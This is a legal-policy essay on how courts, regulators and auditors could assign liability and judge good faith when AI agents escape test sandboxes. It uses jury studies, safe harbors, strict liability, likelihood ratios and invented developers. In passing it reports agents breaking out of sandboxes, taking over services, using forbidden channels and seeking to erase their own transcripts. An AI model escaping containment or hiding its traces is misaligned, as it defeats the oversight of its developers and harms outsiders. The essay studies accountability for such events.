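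Companies that put a higher value on human life faced larger jury awards. Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* that jurors wanted to send a message by choosing a figure above the company's own. A juror might award $2 million against a company that valued a life at $1 million, and $10 million against one that used $7 million.

Real juries have reacted similarly. One jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a minivan's rear door opened in a crash and a six-year-old boy died. According to Viscusi, a stronger latch would have cost Chrysler $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Jurors probably weighed 50 cents against the child's death, rather than the total cost against the few accidents the new latch would have prevented. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General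 Motors (GM) over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, again after hearing about a company risk analysis. But an appeals court threw out the Chrysler award, and a judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, so these awards are larger than what companies finally pay.

Jurors may not be making a mistake. MacCoun points out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that all of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot easily explain why they treated the companies differently. They may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money. That objection is stronger in AI testing than in car safety, because a driver gets a cheaper car in return for some of the risk, while the scheduling firm gets nothing from Halden's savings.

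The mock trials also lacked detail. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) criticizes a wider set of jury experiments, largely funded by Exxon, to which Viscusi contributed. In one of them, only two of the case summary's thirteen sentences presented the defendant's side. Real defendants have lawyers who can explain why an analysis was responsible. This could matter a good deal, since Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* reports a later experiment in which awards depended on how the trial presented the analysis.

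### Do companies respond by writing less?

Viscusi's main example is GM, which gave employees a list of words to avoid in memos, including "safety", "defect" and "dangerous". GM also sold cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine while the car was moving, a fault that it had linked to 124 deaths by 2015. In 2007, GM estimated that a recall would cost about $100 million, but Viscusi found no evidence that anyone estimated how many lives the recall would save.

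The U.S. Department of Transportation values a life at $9.2 million, so preventing 124 deaths would have been worth about $1.14 billion. Nobody knew the death toll in 2007, so this estimate also relies on hindsight. But even eleven expected deaths would have justified the recall, and a short analysis might have shown that.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) traces GM's habits to how courts had treated companies that analyzed risks. This is plausible, but GM is only one company, and it also had an obvious reason to avoid the word "defect", since it was selling the cars. By contrast, Kierans and colleagues cite research in the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance.

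Both findings may be right. Records usually help a company when they show staff trying to prevent an accident, but not when they show managers deciding that an accident would be cheaper than a repair. A developer still needs to keep both kinds, because a serious risk assessment includes the precautions that staff rejected.

Viscusi proposes a safe harbor to encourage companies to do cost-benefit analyses of precautions. If a precaution would have cost more than the harm it would have prevented, with lives valued at the government's figures, the company would not be negligent for rejecting it, and the injured person could not show the analysis to the jury. If the precaution was worthwhile and the company still rejected it, the analysis would get no protection. This is better than rewarding a company just for having a document, because the protection also depends on what the company decided.

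It would still work badly for AI testing, because nobody can calculate P with much confidence. Suppose an outside red team would charge Halden $100,000 to attack the link, and an escape would cost outsiders $2 million. If the attack would reliably find the weakness, it is worth buying when the chance of an escape is above 5%. Halden could write down 2%, skip the attack and claim the safe harbor. A court could check a carmaker's figure against accident records from millions of vehicles, but Halden has only a few hundred pilot runs, which could easily be consistent with both 2% and much less. This kind of safe harbor would therefore reward developers for writing down the lowest estimate they could defend.

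### Policies that courts mistake for good conduct

American employment law offers several decades of evidence on what happens when courts treat paperwork as a sign of good conduct. After Congress banned job discrimination in 1964, employers adopted grievance procedures, written policies and formal evaluations. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that employers, and later courts, came to treat these as symbols of compliance.

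In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge treated a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it did not. The share of trial court opinions involving deference was between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s and exceeded 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

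In one case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer had a complaints policy, but under it she was supposed to complain to that same supervisor. The court acknowledged this but said that "any reasonable policy will do" and counted the policy in the employer's favor.

After adjusting for the type of case and other factors, an employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each policy the judge deferred to. A 50% chance of winning, for example, would fall to about 25%. The odds dropped almost as much when the judge had not examined the policy as when the judge had examined it and found it adequate.

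The study cannot prove that deference decided these cases, because some judges may have chosen the winner first and cited the policy afterward. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, and it persisted when the rules barred judges from drawing inferences against the employee.

Earlier work by the same group found that judges were especially likely to defer when they had to infer an employer's intent. The same problem could arise in disputes over good faith, which also depend on what people were thinking. A judge who has never seen a sandbox may be even more tempted to defer to a developer's published framework than to a familiar grievance procedure.

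Companies can exploit rewards for documentation. In 2003, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec warned that a firm may adopt a compliance program largely for show, to reduce its liability without changing how it behaves. Some executives used their trading plans in much the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where people formally complied with the rules but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge".

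But some programs do work. According to research that Krieger and colleagues review, agreements with the government that set hiring and promotion targets increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training did little to help them advance. Employers knew that someone would hold them to the targets. The closest equivalent in AI testing would be a promise that an outsider can check, such as stopping every run within ten minutes of an alert.

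### How much would a safe harbor change?

A 2014 study of medical malpractice offers a rough test. Allen Kachalia and colleagues modeled how real claims in Oregon would have ended if the law had protected doctors who followed approved guidelines, and found that few would have ended differently. They suggested that such a rule might improve patient safety more than it would reduce doctors' legal costs, presumably because it would encourage doctors to follow the guidelines.

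This is the best argument for a safe harbor, but it requires guidelines worth following. A medical safe harbor changes the outcome of a case only if a guideline covered the situation, the doctor followed it, and the patient would otherwise have won. AI testing has far fewer settled guidelines than medicine, so a strict safe harbor would probably change even fewer cases, though a loose one could change many more. Illinois SB 3444 required little beyond two published documents, and most developers that needed its protection would have been careless.

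### Paying for the harm regardless of care

Under strict liability, the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, Halden would pay for the scheduling firm's two lost days no matter what it had documented. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend the rule to testing and using advanced models. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at hacking and safeguards are imperfect, so some danger to outsiders remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability would also spare juries from working out what careful AI research looks like.

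Another advantage of the rule is that Halden would gain nothing by writing down a low probability of escape. If its staff privately believe the chance is 10% and an escape would cost Halden $2 million, the expected cost is $200,000. The $100,000 red team is then worth paying for, whether or not a court would ever have learned that Halden considered it. Halden would also have a reason to ask whether it needs to run the test at all, a question courts rarely reach in negligence cases.

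Courts may not accept the comparison with blasting. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine developed around physical injury and property damage, while a hacked company usually loses data and money. The case for strict liability also depends on accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Porcaro calls OpenAI's breach a perfect example, but OpenAI had restarted its tests behind a service that agents had recently taken over. Most of the known escapes of 2026 involved a mistake that someone could have caught, so they are better evidence of negligence than of a danger that care cannot remove. State legislatures could avoid both problems by writing strict liability into law.

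Strict liability helps a victim only if the developer can pay. OpenAI could easily pay for the damage from a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but a small company might go bankrupt. Anthropic has warned its investors that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Insurers also have few past accidents on which to base their prices, and one shared flaw could lead to thousands of claims in a week.

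According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear operators' liability made quick payment possible but left a gap between what victims could receive and what they could lose. Lawmakers could require AI developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount and decide separately who pays for anything larger. An insurer would probably want to see Halden's red-team records before setting a premium. That would also reward good documentation, but the insurer would lose its own money if it trusted the records of a worthless testing program.

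A developer that must pay for every accident may run fewer tests, including ones that protect the public. Suppose a hacking test carries $50,000 of expected harm to outsiders and is worth only $30,000 to Halden, but is worth $1 million to everyone else because it could reveal a dangerous model before release. Halden would skip it under strict liability. This objection is strong if strict liability covers only testing, since a developer could then save money by releasing untested models. It is weaker against Porcaro's version, which also covers harm from using a model, because Halden would have to pay for much of the damage that the test could have prevented. Lawmakers could also require the most important tests, or pay for them.

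The scheduling firm would no longer have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove that Halden's agent caused its loss. This can be hard even when investigators find an agent. During the UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation, one of OpenAI's models used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. If someone had suffered a loss, each developer could have blamed the other.

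A rebuttable presumption would help. If evidence pointed to Halden and it could not produce complete logs of its agents' activity, the court would presume that one of those agents was responsible. Halden would then have a strong reason to keep logs, but would gain nothing from an impressive policy that its staff ignored.

### Compensation for everyone, penalties for bad faith

Lawmakers can impose strict liability and still take good faith into account. They could make the developer compensate outsiders in every case, and let its good faith affect only punishment: punitive damages, a regulator's fines or the loss of permission to run dangerous tests. The EU's regulatory sandboxes already work this way, waiving fines but not liability for damage.

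The table compares this combination with ordinary negligence and with a safe harbor like SB 3444's but extended to smaller accidents. It assumes that Halden has published the right documents and that the scheduling firm can prove whose agent broke in.

| What Halden did | Negligence | Documentation safe harbor | Strict liability, with penalties for fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took every reasonable precaution | No payment | No payment | Compensation, no penalty |
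| Forgot to install an update | Compensation | No payment | Compensation, with a small penalty or none |
| Ignored the engineer's warning | Compensation, perhaps punitive damages | The same as negligence | Compensation and a heavy penalty |
| Told the agent to attack the live system | Compensation, probably punitive damages | The same as negligence | Compensation and the heaviest penalty |

The rules differ most over the forgotten update, the kind of mistake companies make most often. Under the safe harbor, the scheduling firm would bear the cost of Halden's mistake because Halden had published two documents. Under the combination, Halden would pay but would avoid serious punishment because it had been honest.

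Courts and regulators could still mistake a program that exists only on paper for a real one when they set a penalty. That mistake would do less damage because the government would lose a fine, but the victim would still receive compensation. Hindsight would also matter less, because it could inflate a penalty but not affect whether Halden owed compensation.

Who sets the penalty may also matter. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens. But MacCoun notes that at least two other studies found hindsight bias in judges. MacCoun also notes that groups are somewhat less prone to it than individuals, so a jury that deliberates may do better than these experiments suggest.

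The combination would weaken but not remove the incentive to write less. Under a negligence rule, the engineer's message could make Halden lose a case it would otherwise have won. Under strict liability, Halden owes compensation with or without the message, and a frank risk assessment could lower its penalty if staff acted on it. If they ignored it, as the head of testing did, Halden would still have been better off in court without the message. To encourage honest records, penalties would therefore have to be at least as harsh for a missing risk assessment as for an embarrassing one.

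## How should a regulator, a court or an auditor weigh the evidence?

Penalties for bad faith work only if someone can recognize bad faith, but a careful developer and a reckless one may have similar documents. Four questions help tell them apart.

### Four questions to ask about each record

A regulator, court or auditor should check whether a record was written before the outcome was known. A risk assessment written before the test shows what Halden's staff thought while they could still change something. An assessment written a week after the escape is weaker evidence of what the staff thought, because it may reflect their lawyers' views instead.

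Regulators, courts and auditors should give more weight to evidence that an outsider can check. A test plan that an expert can compare with the logs is stronger evidence than an executive's recollection of having been worried, which nobody can check.

Evidence of good faith should count for less if a reckless developer could have produced it just as easily. Any developer can write a safety policy in a few days, and AI has made paperwork even easier to produce. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* quotes a senior Justice Department official who warned of "false approvals and documentation generated by AI". A long, well-organized risk assessment no longer reliably shows even that somebody spent time on it.

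Did staff obey it when obeying was costly? A ban on testing over holidays means little if nobody wanted to test over the holiday.

| Evidence, weakest first | Does it predate the outcome? | Can an outsider check it? | Is it as cheap for a reckless developer? | Does it show costly obedience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Yes | Only the wording | Yes | No |
| Internal risk assessment | Yes, if someone can prove the date | Partly | Nearly | Only if it changed the test |
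| Red-team record with failures and retests | Yes | Yes, by repeating the attacks | No, because good attackers cost money and may find something awkward | Somewhat, if repairs delayed the test |
| Lodged test plan that staff followed | Yes | Yes, against the logs | No, because staff give up the freedom to improvise | Sometimes |
| Test halted at real expense | Yes, if the halt came before any harm | Yes, from logs and bills | No | Yes |

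This ranking is rough. A month of attacks by a strong outside team could easily outweigh a filed plan that committed the developer to very little. A developer also gives up little by halting a test that has already produced the results, so an investigator should find out whether the halt left computers idle or delayed a release, and for how long.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence distinguishes good faith from recklessness. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the developer acted in good faith, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer was reckless. Ratios above 1 favor good faith, ratios below 1 favor recklessness, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither.

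Suppose Halden's staff either honestly believed that their test was acceptably safe, which we can call good faith here, or knew that it wasn't and went ahead. Before seeing any records, we consider the two equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. We then learn three things:

- Halden had a safety policy on file. If 96% of good-faith developers have one and 80% of reckless developers do too, the ratio is 0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2.
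- Halden lodged a test plan and followed it. If 60% of good-faith developers do this and 20% of reckless ones, the ratio is 3.
- An alarm went off, and Halden halted an expensive test. If good-faith developers do this 80% of the time and reckless ones 10%, the ratio is 8.

To update the odds, we multiply them by each ratio:

1 × 1.2 × 3 × 8 = 28.8

Odds of 28.8 to 1 are a probability of 28.8 / 29.8, or about 97%, that Halden acted in good faith.

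Now suppose Halden's plan left the response to alarms up to the head of testing, and she overrode this one without giving reasons. If good-faith developers do that 10% of the time and reckless ones 60%, the ratio is one sixth. The odds become 1.2 × 3 × 1/6 = 0.6, and the probability of good faith falls to about 38%. By contrast, if Halden had halted the test, leaving its policy out of the calculation would lower the probability only from 97% to 96%.

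These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted how often reckless developers halt their tests. The items of evidence are also rarely independent. If Halden's plan required the halt, counting both the plan and the halt at full value partly counts the same self-restraint twice. In the extreme case, where the plan adds nothing once we know about the halt, the probability is 91%.

A developer can also choose which evidence to show. Suppose Halden had ten alarms last year and tells the court only about one that led to a halt. A reckless developer that halts after 10% of alarms has a 65% chance of at least one halt in ten alarms, while a good-faith developer is almost certain to have one. The ratio is about 1.5 instead of 8, so a regulator, court or auditor should ask about every alarm.

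How strongly an override suggests recklessness also depends on how common alarms are. In May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the forbidden message board. In the podcast *The Legal and Policy Ramifications of the OpenAI-Hugging Face Postmortems* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that people would fail to raise an alarm about this only if agents were trying such things all the time. If he is right, honest staff may override many alarms, and one override is weaker evidence of recklessness than the example assumes. But staff who have grown used to escapes are probably being careless.

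Courts have good reason to distrust this kind of arithmetic. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities for details such as a yellow car, a beard and a mustache, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching them all was 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction because no evidence supported the figures and the details overlapped. A judge would be right to keep the 97% away from a jury. The method is more useful as a private check, because whoever uses it has to ask what a reckless company's file would have looked like.

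### The Justice Department's three questions

American prosecutors already weigh similar evidence when deciding whether to charge a company for its employees' crimes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask three questions about the company's compliance program. Is it well designed? Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, meaning with enough resources and authority? Does it work in practice?

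Prosecutors ask many follow-up questions about whether a company followed its rules when doing so hurt its business. They ask whether it has ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns, whether managers kept their commitments when these conflicted with business goals, and why it refused any requests for more compliance resources. They also compare the technology the company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. At Halden, an investigator could compare the computing power used to run agents with the computing power used to monitor them.

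Under the guidance, prosecutors should also look for earlier chances to detect the problem and examine the company's analysis of why it missed them. In OpenAI's case, that would lead them to the on-call advice of June 27. They should also ask whether the company learns from the troubles of others in its industry. The UK's AI Security Institute could fairly be asked the same about its July evaluation.

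The department also guards against hindsight by not treating misconduct alone as proof that a program failed. If the program caught the problem in time for prompt repair and reporting, the department considers that a strong sign that the program was working. By that standard, an escape that Halden's monitor stopped within ten minutes could count in Halden's favor.

The US Department of Justice rejects any "rigid formula" for judging corporate compliance programs, so two prosecutors could read the same file differently, and a developer cannot know in advance what will be enough. Starting with the program's design is also risky because American judges have often credited employers' policies without checking whether they worked. The department's guidance warns prosecutors about a "paper program", one that exists in writing but not in practice. An investigator with little time should probably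 start with the logs and leave the policy until last.

### Reading fault from a system's design and logs

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts look for human fault in the AI system itself. They would not make the AI a legal person, because its developers might then hide behind it. Instead, a court would examine three features of the system as evidence about the people who built it:

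- The goals that developers built into the system, such as what its training rewarded, are evidence of intent.
- The system's ability to predict harm, including any risks flagged in its logs, is evidence of what the developer could have foreseen.
- The system's safeguards, and how easily someone could get around them, are evidence of care.

The proposal has a precedent in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, in which a federal appeals court allowed jurors to combine what different employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. Other courts have been more reluctant to use this approach to prove a guilty mind. If a court accepted it, the argument that no single employee knew all the facts before July 7 would help OpenAI less.

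Mukherjee and Chang developed their method for harms such as car crashes, biased hiring and price-fixing, and it needs some changes to suit dangerous tests. Halden built its agent to hack, so the agent's goal could look like criminal intent unless the court also considers that Halden told it to attack only a mock server. Halden also removed the model's safeguards on purpose, so the court should look for evidence of care mainly in the sandbox and the monitoring.

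The most useful part of the proposal, and the most debatable, is that a developer would count as having known about any danger identified in its system's logs. Suppose Halden's agent writes at 2:10 a.m. that the link leads outside the sandbox, and uses it at 2:11. It would be unfair to say that Halden knew of the danger in the ordinary sense, because nobody could have read the entry in time. The entry is still good evidence that a live monitor could have raised the alarm, and therefore of negligence. If the same warning had sat in the logs for three weeks, it would be much stronger evidence of negligence, but it would not show recklessness unless someone had read it or deliberately avoided reading it.

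This rule could also discourage developers from keeping logs that might flag risks. *Acting with AI* (2026), a separate proposal on liability for agents, would partly address this problem by treating missing, selective or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design. It would also let a court draw an unfavorable conclusion or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a safe harbor rather than strict liability. A developer would not be at fault for harm that neither reasonable inquiry nor its own system could have predicted, unless weak safeguards made the harm possible. They would also let documented compliance with a recognized standard, such as NIST's risk management framework, create a strong presumption that the developer acted reasonably. That seems too generous for dangerous testing, because a company can document a general framework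 without ever attacking its own sandbox to test it. Mukherjee and Chang accept that some new behavior may be hard to trace to any design choice, and that industry standards may lag behind the technology.

### Three developers, one accident

Three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each lose control of an agent that takes an outsider's system offline for two days.

Alder was careful but unlucky. It filed its plan a month before the test, and an outside red team attacked the sandbox and found two flaws, which Alder fixed. When an alarm went off on the second day, staff stopped all the runs, left $300,000 of computing time unused and missed a release date. They restarted a week later, after an outside reviewer had confirmed the cause and attacked the repaired sandbox. The agent then escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a different component, and the monitor detected the escape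 within 20 minutes.

Alder's best evidence is that it paused testing for a week. A reckless company could have bought the plan and perhaps even the red team, but it would have been strongly tempted to restart the next morning. Alder looks honest, and it also looks careful unless an easy precaution would have stopped the second escape.

Birch was honest but careless. It had a two-page policy and had not lodged a plan. In its risk assessment, Birch identified the outside link as the weakest point and called for the maker's update to be installed, but it named nobody to do this, and three weeks later the update was still missing. When the alarm sounded, the engineer on duty stopped the test without waiting for permission, but the agent had already got out.

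With ratios of 1.2 for the policy and 8 for the halt, the probability that Birch acted in good faith is about 91%. Birch was still negligent, because it didn't install an update that would have taken an afternoon. The calculation compares honest belief with recklessness, and a company can honestly believe that its test is safe because it forgot to check. To judge care, the decider must compare what Birch did with what a reasonable developer would have done.

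Cedar was well documented but reckless. It had a 60-page policy, a lodged plan and an auditor's certificate. Its last six risk assessments were almost identical, and each was approved within a minute of being completed. The plan let the head of testing decide how to respond to alarms. When one sounded at 11 p.m., she typed "proceed" and gave no reason.

The earlier figures give a 38% probability of good faith. That would be just low enough to find recklessness in a civil case, where the standard is more likely than not, but far too high for a criminal conviction. An investigator should look for more evidence. Suppose a message shows that she knew an agent had reached the internet, and such a message is ten times as likely to exist if she was reckless as if she acted in good faith. The probability of good faith then falls to about 6%. Cedar's file is much the thickest of the three, so a decider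 who only counted documents would have ranked it first.

### What each decider can demand

A court can order both sides to hand over documents and can make witnesses testify under oath, but usually only after someone has sued. It should ask for all the messages around each alarm and restart, including those that led to no action.

A regulator can often demand documents before it sues, though California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests this power may not be enough. The regulator should start with a dated list of every escape, which makes it hard for a developer to show only the ones it handled well.

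An auditor can see only what a contract or a law allows. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and how a company allocates its computing power, which would help to show what the company gave up by halting. They also want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. The auditor should choose which alarms to examine, because a developer would naturally offer the ones it handled well.

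Investigators who come by invitation, as METR and Redwood Research did, are in the weakest position. Salib points out that agents may have compromised some of OpenAI's internal systems after the Hugging Face breach, and that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover this. He thinks outsiders may need continuous access that companies cannot refuse. He notes that these agents had looked for ways to erase their own transcripts, whereas an airplane does not try to deceive crash investigators.

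### From a smaller fine to immunity

Stronger evidence should earn more protection. The Justice Department already has a similar scale for corporate crime. Under a policy announced in March 2026, it will decline to prosecute companies that voluntarily disclose misconduct, cooperate and repair the damage, unless aggravating circumstances exist (U.S. Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*). A company that narrowly fails to qualify can get an agreement not to prosecute and a penalty reduced by 50% to 75% (A&O Shearman, *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, 2026). For other companies, the reduction is at most 50% (Simpson Thacher, *DOJ's Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

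This scale mostly rewards conduct after the offense, which makes sense if the aim is to get companies to confess. A scale for AI testing should give more weight to evidence from before the accident and require more evidence where a mistake would hurt the victim.

| Protection | Evidence it should require | Who loses if the evidence misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller fine | Honest records from before the accident, and prompt disclosure after it | The public, which loses part of a fine |
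| Presumption of care | A lodged plan that staff followed, tested containment, and an outsider's check of both | The regulator or victim, who must find evidence of carelessness |
| No fine | All of the above, plus an authority's approval before the test | The public, which loses the fine and some deterrence |
| Immunity from victims' claims | An official decision that this test is worth its risks, and a fund for victims | The victim, if the fund falls short |

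A published policy alone should earn a developer no credit on this scale. Alder would qualify for the presumption of care, and for a waiver of fines if an authority had approved its plan. Birch might get a smaller fine. None of the three should get immunity, because even excellent evidence of care does not compensate an outsider for a lost system.

If developers had to pay compensation however careful they had been, the presumption of good faith would affect only penalties. Under ordinary negligence law, it would also make the victim's claim harder to prove. The victim should therefore see the logs before having to rebut the presumption.

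### Which facts should forfeit protection?

Concealment is the clearest reason to withdraw protection, because all of these protections depend on records. A developer that falsifies or destroys its records, or lies to a regulator, should lose every protection that relied on those records. A company should not lose its protection because one engineer hid a mistake, provided managers correct the record as soon as they find out. Relying on legal privilege in good faith should not count as concealment, but a developer that withholds its logs should not expect a presumption of care.

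Anyone who restarts testing after an unexplained breach should also lose protection for whatever happens next. Examples are the last doses in the French trial of BIA 10-2474 and OpenAI's July 7 restart. OpenAI could object that it had an explanation for its breach, because it knew which weaknesses the agents had used. But it could explain less well why agents kept looking for a way out.

A rule on restarting tests after a model gets out of its sandbox would have to specify whether the developer must explain how the model got out or why it misbehaved. Finding out why a model misbehaves can take months, and a ban on testing until then would stop some research that makes models safer. A sensible compromise would let the developer restart once it had explained how the model got out and an outsider had tried and failed to break the repaired sandbox. If the developer could not explain how the model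 got out, it could test only in a sandbox with no outside connection.

An alarm override with no recorded reason is harder to judge. A tired engineer might forget to write the note, so after one such override the developer should probably lose its presumption of care but still be eligible for a reduced fine. If there is a pattern of such overrides, the developer should lose its eligibility for the reduced fine as well.

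Under the Justice Department's policy, a company can lose its path to avoiding prosecution if the offense was serious, the misconduct was widespread, the harm was severe, or the company had a criminal case against it in the past five years, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Repeated and widespread failures would also be good reasons to deny leniency in AI testing. The severity of the harm is a weaker reason, because Alder's agent might by bad luck have landed in a hospital and Cedar's in an abandoned website. Severe harm should increase the compensation, but it is weak evidence of how careful the developer was.

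### Who should have to prove it?

People harmed by AI often cannot see the records they would need to prove fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes European reforms and proposals that address this problem by moving part of the burden of proof to developers, often through rebuttable presumptions. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive along these lines but never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive.

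Developers can reasonably object that it is hard to prove that nobody at a large company was careless, and that a jury that knows about the accident may find any proof of care inadequate. A small developer might also lose cases because it could not afford elaborate records, even if its tests were safe.

Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer. A developer that wants protection should prove that it met the conditions, since it has the plan and the logs, but the regulator should have to prove recklessness if it wants to punish it. If the developer lost or never kept a record that the law required, the burden on that point should move to the developer.

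This division matters most when the evidence is nearly balanced. Suppose Halden has its policy and its lodged plan, but the log of how staff answered the alarm is missing. If a reckless developer is four times as likely to lose such a log as one acting in good faith, the odds of good faith are 1.2 × 3 × 1/4 = 0.9, or a probability of about 47%. A court that required clear proof of recklessness would find in Halden's favour, but one that required Halden to account for the missing log would probably find against it. The second approach gives other developers a good reason to keep their logs.
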